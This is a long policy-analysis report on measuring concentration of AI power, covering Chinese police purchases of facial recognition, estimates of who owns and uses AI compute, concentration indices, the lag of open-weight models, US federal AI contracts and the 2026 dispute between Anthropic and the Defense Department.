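Governments often publish their contracts, so their purchases of surveillance systems can sometimes be traced. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses such records to study facial recognition in China. The study matched 2,997,105 procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019, taken from a Chinese Ministry of Finance database, to a list of 7,837 facial-recognition firms. This yielded 28,023 contracts between these firms and police or other public security agencies. One contract, from August 2018, required a firm to supply a municipal police department in Heilongjiang Province with a system covering at least 30 million people.

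They measured unrest with GDELT, which automatically extracts events from news reports. It contained 9,267 relevant events in China between 2014 and 2020. Only about one in four were protests; the others were political demands and threats, such as calls for a change of leadership or threats of a boycott. The researchers compared prefectures, the administrative level below the province, from one quarter to the next. Their model allowed for permanent differences between prefectures and for nationwide changes over time.

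Prefectures with more unrest bought more facial recognition in the following quarter. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest, about 18 events, was associated with 0.2 standard deviations more contracts, or roughly 0.7 of a contract against an average of 1.7 per quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that officials were responding to it rather than preparing for it.

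Something else, such as rapid local growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, a local thunderstorm can affect whether people gather, but it should have no other effect on what the police buy. Using only the unrest that weather could predict, they estimated a larger effect, between 0.35 and 0.38. That result depends partly on how the data were randomly divided. Over 100 random divisions the median was 0.24, so the simpler estimate of 0.2 is probably safer.

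The study also tested whether facial recognition reduced unrest. Weather that favours unrest led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more of the technology. An increase of one standard deviation in past purchases reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. This result is significant only at the 10% level in the basic model, but the evidence is stronger once the model accounts for population. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that the result arose simply because well-run prefectures had both more technology and less unrest.

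A less prominent finding is that a year after police departments bought facial recognition, they were hiring significantly fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs instead of patrol jobs. This is rare quantitative evidence of a security force substituting AI for staff, and it bears directly on whether AI lets rulers manage with fewer people. However, it covers only recruitment, and patrol officers are not necessarily the people who would refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

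The firms benefited too. A firm's software output rose by 48.6% within two years of its first public security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, and such firms became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI innovation can reinforce each other, but they do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

### What the contracts leave out

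The contracts do not state a political motive. Beraja and colleagues infer one from the timing and acknowledge that they never observe it directly. A police chief who buys cameras after a riot may want to identify dissidents, catch looters or impress a superior.

Their main analysis also excludes contracts signed by provincial and central governments. It therefore omits much of the buying in Xinjiang, the region known for mass surveillance of Uyghurs, where the provincial government issued almost 40% of the public security AI contracts. It also counts all contracts equally, so the system for 30 million people has the same weight as a minor upgrade.

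Censorship of the news could distort the unrest figures. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, that counts from sources such as Radio Free Asia are very similar, and that the results hold when protests, demands and threats are analysed separately. Those are good answers for the years they studied, but the contract data end in 2019, before today's AI models existed, and the method works only as long as a government keeps publishing its purchases.

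### After the AI Global Surveillance Index

The best-known attempt to track AI surveillance worldwide was the AI Global Surveillance Index, which Feldstein published in 2019 in the Carnegie report *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*. It used news reports, company announcements and similar sources to record which countries had the technology and who supplied it. Its bibliography had about 1,300 entries on 75 countries. Feldstein updated the index in 2022, but it is now mainly of historical interest. Its data predate the current generation of AI, and it did not distinguish countries that used the technology to control traffic from those that used it to track dissidents. Feldstein's Digital Repression Index cannot replace it because it has no question about AI.

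Beraja and colleagues used the bibliography to identify Chinese firms' exports. For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) assembled the closest thing to a successor, a larger dataset on the global trade in surveillance AI. They found that China exports far more of this technology than any other country, and that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import it. These countries are especially likely to buy from China after unrest at home, the same pattern the earlier study found inside China. The imports coincide with a broader decline in the buyers' institutions, but this does not establish that the technology caused the decline.

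Trade data don't record what governments buy from firms in their own countries, so the dataset is least informative about the countries with the strongest AI industries, above all China and the United States.

### Owning a tool, using it, and using it against opponents

A contract is good evidence that a government has a surveillance system or soon will, but weaker evidence that the government uses it, because systems can arrive late, fail to work or sit idle. Use is more likely when the buyer also makes complementary changes, since an agency is unlikely to reorganise recruitment around a system it doesn't use. Chinese police who bought facial recognition after unrest also bought more high-resolution cameras, which supply the images, and changed whom they hired.

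Use against opponents is harder to establish because it depends on whom the operators search for. The evidence would be in search logs, watchlists and case files, which police forces rarely publish. Outsiders instead have individual cases, such as the searched phones in Serbia or the surveillance of activists in Minnesota. These cases usually become public because a victim, a journalist or a court exposes them, so more are recorded in countries where exposure is still possible. A country may have no known cases because there is no abuse or because nobody is left who can report it.

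A government can move from ordinary to political use of surveillance software without buying anything, which makes early warning difficult. One of the products that Beraja and colleagues classified as surveillance software helps parents find lost children. A police force with a similar system could search for faces from a demonstration on the same afternoon. Purchase records would show no new contract, network tests would find no newly blocked websites, and experts would not rate that year until the next one.

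## Outside estimates of who holds computing power and the best models

Democracy indices and police contracts cover governments but not the companies that build the most capable AI models. Developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they use and often say little about unreleased models, so outsiders have to estimate both. Chips are easier to estimate because they are expensive, need buildings with large power supplies, and mostly come from one publicly traded company, Nvidia.

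Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measures computing power ("compute") in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the same figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This allows a rough comparison between different chips, although their usefulness in practice depends on the task.

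### How Epoch AI infers who owns the chips

Nvidia publishes its revenue but seldom names the final buyers, and it often sells through firms that assemble servers. To work around this, Epoch AI's *Methodology* first estimates how many chips Nvidia sold, mainly from its revenue and reported average prices. It then uses Nvidia's comments on its quarterly results, in which the company attributed about half of data-centre revenue to "large cloud service providers" for most of 2025. Epoch AI takes this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. These four and Meta are the American hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres.

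The researchers divide Nvidia's data-centre revenue among its customers using estimates from analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia. The analysts' figures for 2024 imply that Microsoft provided about 21% of that revenue, Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google 8% each.

The researchers checked their estimates against companies' capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, the proportion of its capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen while Meta was rapidly expanding its AI business. They found that implausible and raised the share to about 13%. The check works less well for Amazon, whose capital spending also covers warehouses, and for Google, which fills many data centres with chips it designed itself.

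The last step converts dollars into chips. Hyperscalers reportedly pay 5% to 10% less than other customers. If they account for a share h of the market and get a discount d, each of their dollars buys (1 − hd)/(1 − d) times as many chips as it would at the average price. If h is one half, that is 3% to 6% more. Epoch AI assigns Google's and Amazon's custom chips to the companies themselves and Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group. It then repeats the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the median and a 90% range.

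These estimates depend heavily on the analysts, whose latest company-by-company figures date from January 2025. Revisions can be large. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million after switching from its own inferences to Amazon's disclosures, according to its *Changelog* (2026) for chip sales. An independent check is becoming possible because Epoch AI's *AI data centers* project now tracks 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

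Smuggled chips are the largest known gap in these estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, excluding chips obtained in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI later estimated that those chips amount to between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 400,000 that Nvidia sold to China legally. Including them would raise the Chinese share to between 7% and 13%. The American hyperscalers would still be far ahead, but anyone using the 5% figure to judge whether export controls were working could be badly misled.

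### Why both 71% and "about two-thirds" circulate

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In a Substack post, Epoch AI instead gave their share as "about two-thirds", up from roughly 60%.

The most likely reason is that Epoch AI counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice. According to its *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data, the chips had also remained in the category for all other owners, which inflated the world total by about 5% until the researchers corrected it on 15 April 2026. That error would turn a share of 71% into 68%, which is close to two-thirds. Epoch AI has not confirmed this explanation, and its announcement of 6 April already gives a share of "over 70%", which doesn't fit unless someone updated the page later.

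CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure. This figure is easy to confuse with the previous two, but it covers three companies instead of five, and spending on all kinds of cloud services instead of ownership of AI chips.

All of Epoch AI's figures show the hyperscalers' share rising by several percentage points in under two years. That trend is more informative than the exact level, as long as the figures being compared come from the same version of the data. Comparing the old 60% with the new 71% would overstate the rise by about three points.

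### Owning, renting and using

The company that owns a chip often isn't the one that uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies. Google owns computing power equal to about 5 million H100 chips, a quarter of the world total, but it rents much of this out and uses some for search and advertising, so its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, gets only part of it.

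Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median (thousand H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251 to 2,185 | Its own figures for electrical power |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008 to 2,549 | Assumed share of Google's chips |
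| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842 to 1,717 | A rival's estimate of its electrical power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606 to 1,638 | Assumed share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551 to 700 | Tracking of its data centres |

The ranges differ because the evidence behind them differs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that OpenAI disclosed that its computing capacity drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch converts this into 1.74 million H100-equivalents, using Nvidia's sales mix and the power each type of server needs. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives a similar figure of 1.64 million.

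The evidence on Anthropic is weaker because it starts from an investor memo by OpenAI, which had an interest in how its competitor looked. In the memo, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have expanded late in the year or paid less for its chips.

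OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is well within the margin of error. Google ranks far ahead of OpenAI in ownership of computing power, but the two are about level in use. Ownership shows who could withdraw computing power from others, and use shows who can train and run the most capable systems.

It can be unclear even which company is using a given set of computers. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on computers that OpenAI probably cannot redirect to research. Epoch AI leaves this capacity out of OpenAI's total and says that such choices could change the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10% to 25%.

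The figures are also almost a year old in a market that changes quickly. OpenAI's compute grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the year before. SpaceX now rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google.

### Working out a concentration index

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the standard measure of how concentrated a market is. It is the sum of the squares of each participant's percentage share, and it ranges from near 0, when there are many small holders, to 10,000, when there is only one. Squaring gives large holders extra weight, so one company with 40% adds 1,600 to the index, while four companies with 10% each together add only 400. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized holders that would produce the same score.

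The five medians in the table add up to 6.127 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's share of that total is 28.4%, DeepMind's 25.8%, Anthropic's 19.4%, Meta's 16.3% and SpaceXAI's 10.0%. The squares of the unrounded shares add up to about 2,220, equivalent to 4.5 equal-sized holders. If OpenAI and DeepMind merged, they would hold 54.3% and the sum of squares would rise to about 3,690, equivalent to 2.7 equal-sized holders.

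The score of 2,220 is above 1,800, the level beyond which American competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated. But any list of five holders scores at least 2,000, even if their shares are equal, so most of the 2,220 comes from Epoch AI's decision to cover five developers. The wide error ranges have little effect by comparison, since the most even and most uneven values within them give scores of about 2,060 and 2,810.

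Leaving out everyone else inflates both results. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, assuming that chips take three months to go from sale to use. The median estimates for the five developers add up to 38% of that total. Measured against it, the five contribute about 325 points to the index, or 540 after the hypothetical merger. The remaining users would add something, but a single unlisted user would need more than two-fifths of the world's AI compute to bring the score back to 2,220.

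The five developers do not make up the whole market, but they may be moving toward that. Epoch AI illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it each year while the world total triples. They would hold about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. This is not a forecast, because Epoch AI doubts that such growth could continue without an enormous expansion of chip production. A rising share of the world total would be a far better warning sign than the HHI of a fixed list of companies.

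### What happens when researchers count something else

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) counted relationships between organisations. They ran monthly web searches on 36 model providers from November 2022, collected over 13,000 documents, and had a language model extract every partnership, investment, sale and similar tie. They checked 50 of these ties by hand and found 45 correct in every field and one with the wrong status. They could not verify the other four.

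The researchers found a Gini coefficient of 0.835 among 3,677 companies, on a scale of inequality from 0 (all have the same amount) to 1 (one has everything). The best-connected tenth of companies held 80% of the ties. Yet the HHI was only 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1 (200 on the scale used above), and 0.054 (540) for chips and other computing hardware, the most concentrated part of the network.

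The two measures seem to conflict because they respond differently to small companies. If a thousand start-ups with one partnership each joined the network, the Gini coefficient would rise because more companies would have a tiny share of the partnerships, while the HHI would barely change. The network has grown a great deal. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, and their Gini coefficients trend upwards. But they report that the equivalent number of equal-sized companies has also risen, which means that concentration has fallen as measured by the HHI.

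The number of ties a company has is also a poor guide to its importance. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, performs about 90% of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, yet it isn't among the 15 best-connected companies, while the data-storage firm Snowflake is. All 15 were among the 36 providers that the search started from. Cen and colleagues warn that their coverage is best around those providers, and that weighting companies by revenue would probably show more concentration.

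Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the HHI for each stage of production, from minerals to finished models. Concentration is moderate among model providers and cloud companies but extreme among the suppliers of a few physical inputs. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

Counting by country changes the result again. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that about 75% of the computing power in its sample of AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15% was in China, which gives an HHI of about 5,850. These shares measure location rather than ownership, and customers abroad can use many of the machines remotely.

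| What is counted | HHI (0 to 10,000) | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Ties between AI companies | 200 | Cen and colleagues |
| Compute used by five developers, as shares of the world total | at least 325 | Epoch AI |
| Frontier models produced in 2025, by developer | about 490 | Akimitsu |
| Ties in computing hardware | 540 | Cen and colleagues |
| Model use on one routing platform, by provider | about 1,150 | Akimitsu |
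| Cloud infrastructure, by company | 1,410 | Akimitsu |
| Compute used by five developers, as if there were no others | 2,220 | Epoch AI |
| Frontier models produced in early 2026, by country | about 5,540 | Akimitsu |
| Location of AI supercomputers, by country | about 5,850 | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| Advanced chip packaging, by company | 8,100 | Akimitsu |
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | 10,000 | Akimitsu |

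Someone could use an accurate number from the top of this table to argue that AI is competitive, or one from the bottom to argue that it isn't. The sensible choice of number depends on the threat. A government worried about a foreign embargo should look at the physical inputs, and one worried about a domestic company should look at who can use the most compute and the best models.

### How far behind the public models are

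Chips matter to power concentration mainly because of the models they run. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, limit how exclusive a capability can be. Researchers therefore measure how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that open-weight models had trailed the best models by about four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on an index that combines many benchmarks, slightly wider than in October 2025. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. Raschka used benchmark scores from a different organisation, so the two estimates do not show that the lag has shortened. The lag also varies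 by subject. In October, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in cybersecurity.

How many months a model lags behind the best closed models depends on both the gap in their scores and how fast those closed models improve. An 8-point gap is a four-month lag if the best closed models gain 24 points a year, but an eight-month lag if they gain 12. When progress speeds up, the lag can therefore shrink while the gap in ability stays the same or grows.

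Open weights also spread access to a model more widely than the capacity to run it at scale, because downloading a model does not provide the chips. A small company might run a few copies of an excellent model, while a hyperscaler could run a very large number.

### Why a short public lag can hide a long private lead

These comparisons cover only released models. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in July, and an open-weight model matches it in October. The published lag would be three months, but the developer would have had the capability for nine months by then.

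The published lag can shrink while the leading developers' private lead grows. If these developers stopped releasing their best models, the public frontier would stop advancing, open-weight models would catch up with it, and the lag would fall to zero. A shrinking lag is therefore reassuring only if developers are still releasing their best models about as quickly as before.

There are signs that developers hold back some of their best models. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis while only selected users had access to it. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer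 check every step. Outsiders can tell from such a result that a capable unreleased model exists, but not when the developer finished it or what else it can do. Finding out who inside the company may use it is harder still, and usually takes an audit or an insider.

A private lead might grow partly because developers can use their unreleased models to build the next ones. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability is how much AI speeds up AI research. They believe outsiders' estimates of this from indirect signals would be far less reliable than developers' own monitoring, but that developers may be reluctant to share what they find. They did not test this judgement, but it is plausible because the relevant records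 are inside the companies.

Governments now affect the release of models too. A Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), describes a June US executive order that called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

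These interventions make the public record harder to interpret. When a leading model is withdrawn, the best model available to the public is a weaker one, so open-weight models appear to lag less even though the withdrawn model is as capable as before. Early access also lets the government examine, and perhaps use, a capability before the public has it. The thirty-day access period is short, but a monitor should record any extension and who in government gets access.

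### From market share to political power

The economist Carl Shapiro, whose 2019 argument Akimitsu summarises, warns that concentration alone is not a reliable measure even of market power. A broad category may not correspond to any real market. A company may also have gained its share by being better than its rivals, so the cause of the increase matters. Concentration is even less reliable as a measure of political power, because a dominant company may be unable to make a government or a population do anything.

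Akimitsu replies that the warning applies less to inputs that nobody can replace. If gallium, a metal used in chips, made up 0.1% of a chip's cost, a 10% rise in its price would raise the chip's cost by only about 0.01%. But manufacturers could not make the chip without gallium. The supplier's leverage comes from being able to stop deliveries, so a small cost share doesn't reduce it. China, which produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, banned exports of it to the United States in 2024.

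This argument works well for gallium and chip-printing machines but does not easily extend to AI models, because a customer who loses one model can often switch to another that is nearly as good, at least while several developers compete. The argument also leaves open who has the leverage. ASML has a perfect monopoly by the HHI, yet governments can use export controls to decide where its machines may go. Anthropic had some of the best models in the world in June 2026, but the Commerce Department was still able to make it withdraw two of them. In both cases, a company's control over something scarce gave leverage to the state with authority over the company. A rise in a company's market share could therefore be an early sign of concentrated state power.

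A supplier with a small market share can also have a lot of leverage. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that belongs to its competitor SpaceX. That is equivalent to about a quarter of all the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. SpaceX owns only a few percent of the world's AI chips, so it adds little to the HHI, but it could seriously disrupt Anthropic by ending the lease. The extent of the disruption would depend on the contract and on how quickly Anthropic could find other chips. The same questions apply to a government that depends on one AI supplier, and some of them can be answered by reading its contracts.

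### Whether a lead in capability lasts

Who holds the most computing power would not matter much for long if everyone's AI ended up about equally capable. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) investigates when that would happen. It compares a rich developer, whose spending on compute grows exponentially, with a poorer one, whose spending stays constant. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. After t years, the rich developer has effective compute of bᵗC₀ and the poorer one has aᵗC₀, where C₀ is the starting amount and b is larger than a. If P(C) is the performance achievable with compute C, their AI becomes equally capable when the gap P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) shrinks to zero.

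They prove that the gap closes whenever performance has an upper limit, such as 100% on a test. If there is no limit and growth is reasonably regular, the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than log log C, which itself grows extremely slowly.

The gap between two models can therefore shrink on one measure and grow on another. Suppose a cheap model makes an error on 1% of the steps in a task and an expensive one on 0.1%. On a ten-step task, the cheap model succeeds about 90% of the time and the expensive one about 99%. If both error rates fall by a factor of ten, the success rates rise to about 99% and 99.9%, and the gap shrinks from about nine percentage points to one. But the longest task the cheap model can finish half the time grows from about 69 steps to 693, and the expensive model's grows from about 693 to 6,931, so the gap in task length grows tenfold.

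The first measure is the right one for some purposes. Any budget smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a better chess program gives its owner no further advantage over human players. Surveillance may be similar if a cheap system can already identify nearly everyone at a demonstration. Contests between AI systems are different because rewards can depend on rank, and a slightly better model may win everything. Fogelson and colleagues note that their framework does not cover rewards of this kind. Breaking into a defended computer network is closer to such a contest than to a test with a maximum score.

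Their proof also assumes that advances in algorithms reach everyone. They acknowledge that developers may keep some advances secret, which would slow the others down, and that gaps can widen for a long time before they close.

The convergence argument is therefore strongest over the long run, but convergence that comes late offers the least protection against a seizure of power, because a lead only has to last long enough to be used. If a leader used a year's advantage to disable the courts and replace the army's officers, cheap models of equal ability would arrive too late to reverse that.

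## Government contracts and inventories: supplier dependence and automated security work

Many governments publish what they buy, and their contracts can help observers judge supplier dependence, meaning how much a government would lose, and for how long, if one supplier withdrew or the government removed it. A company has leverage over a government that cannot replace it, but a government that can easily replace any company has less reason to listen when one refuses a request.

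### What contract records show and leave out

A published US federal contract normally names the supplier, agency and term, and describes the purchase in a line or two. It also gives two very different amounts. Obligated funds are what the government has committed to pay so far. Potential value is the most it could pay if it used every option and placed every order the contract allows.

The supplier named in a contract may not be the company the agency depends on most. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, found 827 contracts that mentioned Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Any contractor can build a government product on Azure, which also offers OpenAI's models. An agency might therefore buy a product from a consulting firm, and the record might name only that firm, even though the product runs on Microsoft's computers and relies on an OpenAI model.

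Public records leave out classified contracts and sometimes omit the price of unclassified ones. CSET found that the Defense Department had twice as many contracts with the AI company DataRobot as the Department of Homeland Security did, but only about a seventh of the reported spending. The Defense contracts were also more likely to omit the amount, so it is unclear which department spent more. CSET's data end in early 2023, so its totals are out of date, but missing prices would distort a comparison in any year.

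### What Brookings counted

Denford, Dawson and Desouza have collected federal AI contracts in three batches since 2022. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published the latest results in May as *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026). The results include every new contract with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in its description.

| Start of contracts | Number | Obligated | Potential value | Obligated as share of potential |
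|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 to January 2022 | 472 | $261 million | $355 million | 74% |
| January 2022 to September 2023 | 489 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 15% |
| September 2023 to March 2026 | 1,743 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 8% |

The $91.8 billion in potential value is almost 13 times what the government had committed to pay. Most of it is in contracts under which agencies price and place each order separately, so much of the money may never be spent. The gap between the two amounts has also widened with each batch, so potential value is a worse guide to spending than it was in 2022.

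The Defense Department accounts for $90.7 billion, or 98.9%, of the potential value in the latest batch, but only 76% of the contracts. Neither percentage measures its share of the money spent.

Growth rates need similar care. Obligations rose more than tenfold between the last two batches, but the latest batch covers about 30 months and the previous one about 20, so the monthly increase is roughly sevenfold. Some of the published growth rates also don't match the totals. The potential value of Defense contracts rose from $4.3 billion to $90.7 billion, an increase of about 2,000%, but the published rate is 1,605%.

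A shared contract's ceiling is also easy to count more than once. CSET describes a $9 billion cloud contract that the Defense Department split among Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. Entering the full ceiling for each company would give a total of $36 billion.

A more serious weakness for this purpose is that the keyword search misses a language model inside a product that the contract calls "data analytics", and counts the full value of a large contract even if the description mentions AI only in passing. In a companion article, *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, Dawson, Denford and Desouza name Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC among the firms that dominate total contract value. None of the five develops frontier models. A concentration index built from these contracts would describe the companies that assemble government systems but provide almost no information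 about whose models those systems use.

A government can buy from many firms and still depend on one, because a hundred suppliers of minor tools can't replace the one that runs a critical system. Denford and colleagues consider it healthy that 87% of the firms have only one or two contracts, but this is weak evidence against dependence. Their finding that agencies awarded a significant number of contracts without competition is more useful. They think the agencies probably believed only one firm could do the work. If that is right, these contracts show where the government already sees no substitute, though officials may also skip competition to save time.

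### The Army's agreement with Palantir

In 2025, the US Army merged 75 contracts for Palantir's software into one agreement with a ceiling of $10 billion over up to ten years. The Army gets bulk discounts and negotiates once instead of dozens of times, but it also risks lock-in, where a customer stays with a supplier despite a better offer because switching is too difficult or expensive. A competitor that could once have proved itself on a single contract now has to persuade a unit to leave an arrangement that the rest of the Army shares, move its data, retrain its staff and rebuild whatever it has added to the software.

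Standard indicators measure this dependence poorly. When the Army merged its Palantir contracts, the number of contracts fell by 74 in a day, although the Army depended on Palantir as much as before. The $10 billion ceiling overstates the Army's commitment, because the Army can stop placing orders. Whether it could stop in practice depends on how quickly its units could switch to another supplier's software, and neither the price nor the length of the contract shows that.

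### What Anthropic and the Pentagon demanded

In 2026, the Defense Department had an unplanned test of its dependence on another supplier, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic had supplied a version of Claude for national security work since March 2025, mostly through other companies' platforms, including Maven, a Palantir system for analysing intelligence data. It also had a direct agreement with the department worth up to $200 million over two years. A search of contracts for Anthropic's name could have found that agreement but not the use of Claude in Maven.

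The fullest account of the dispute is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin wrote in August. In autumn 2025, the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

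On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he threatened either to designate it a supply-chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Defense Department to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within a week, Anthropic was formally designated a supply-chain risk under two different laws.

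The department's central argument was about who commands the military. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. According to Michael, Anthropic had also said that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Thayer (2026) defends the department's position for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military can't base its plans on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system.

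Anthropic replied that its limits reflected what Claude could do reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms. It objected to the department using a law against sabotage to punish a company for its public statements, when the department could have bought from someone else. Anthropic had offered several times to help with a transition.

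The two forbidden uses matter here because they are the ones where AI would replace people who could refuse. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the only remaining limit is the law, which government lawyers interpret first and courts may review much later or never. But a company's veto would also concentrate power, since nobody elected its executives.

### How long it took to remove Claude

The California court's record shows that civilian agencies stopped using Claude very quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. But the speed of removal is weak evidence of how long it takes to replace a system. On 2 March, the Department of Health and Human Services was still asking its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that it had no ready list of either.

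The military took much longer. The department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. In July, the Air Force Research Laboratory told contractors to find and remove all of them by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Maven had switched months earlier and that Michael expected to finish the move by the end of September. By early October, the department had stopped using Claude, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

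The replacement therefore took about seven months from the president's order, under favourable conditions. Several competitors had strong models, the department was determined, and Anthropic was under orders to keep providing its services in the meantime. The engineers may have needed less than seven months, because court rulings changed what the department could enforce during that period.

Michael said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whoever made it. He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. An official defending a forced change would be likely to say this, and the department has not published a comparison. Vincent also quotes an unnamed official who said that work that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes at home with Claude. The official attributed the difference to restrictions on the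 government's platform, such as the lack of AI agents, so the anecdote doesn't show that the replacement models are worse.

Maven is the most informative part of this episode because the model inside it changed while Palantir's software stayed. Models turned out to be fairly easy to replace, at least when several are about equally good, but nobody has tested how long it would take to replace Palantir.

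According to news reports that the California court cites, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model in the spring, around the time the rest of the department was removing Claude. Anthropic had announced Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work. The agency's choice is consistent with it seeing no equal substitute for that purpose, although it may have had other reasons.

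### How much the company depended on the government

Anthropic's direct agreement had an average ceiling of $100 million a year. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of government measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars, and its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%. Even a $2 billion loss would be twenty times the agreement's average annual ceiling. The government offered no evidence against Anthropic's estimates, though a company seeking an injunction has good reason to choose high ones.

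The difference came from Hegseth's order to contractors. A company with a large private business can survive losing one government contract, but it might not survive losing every customer that also sells to the military. Spending records could not have shown this risk, because it came from contracts between private companies.

In late March, Judge Lin suspended the wider ban, but in April the D.C. Circuit appeals court declined to suspend the designation under the other law. As MeriTalk explained at the time, defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it for anything else. Anthropic never accepted the department's terms, so heavy government pressure on a supplier does not prove that the government controls it.

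### Where the courts stand

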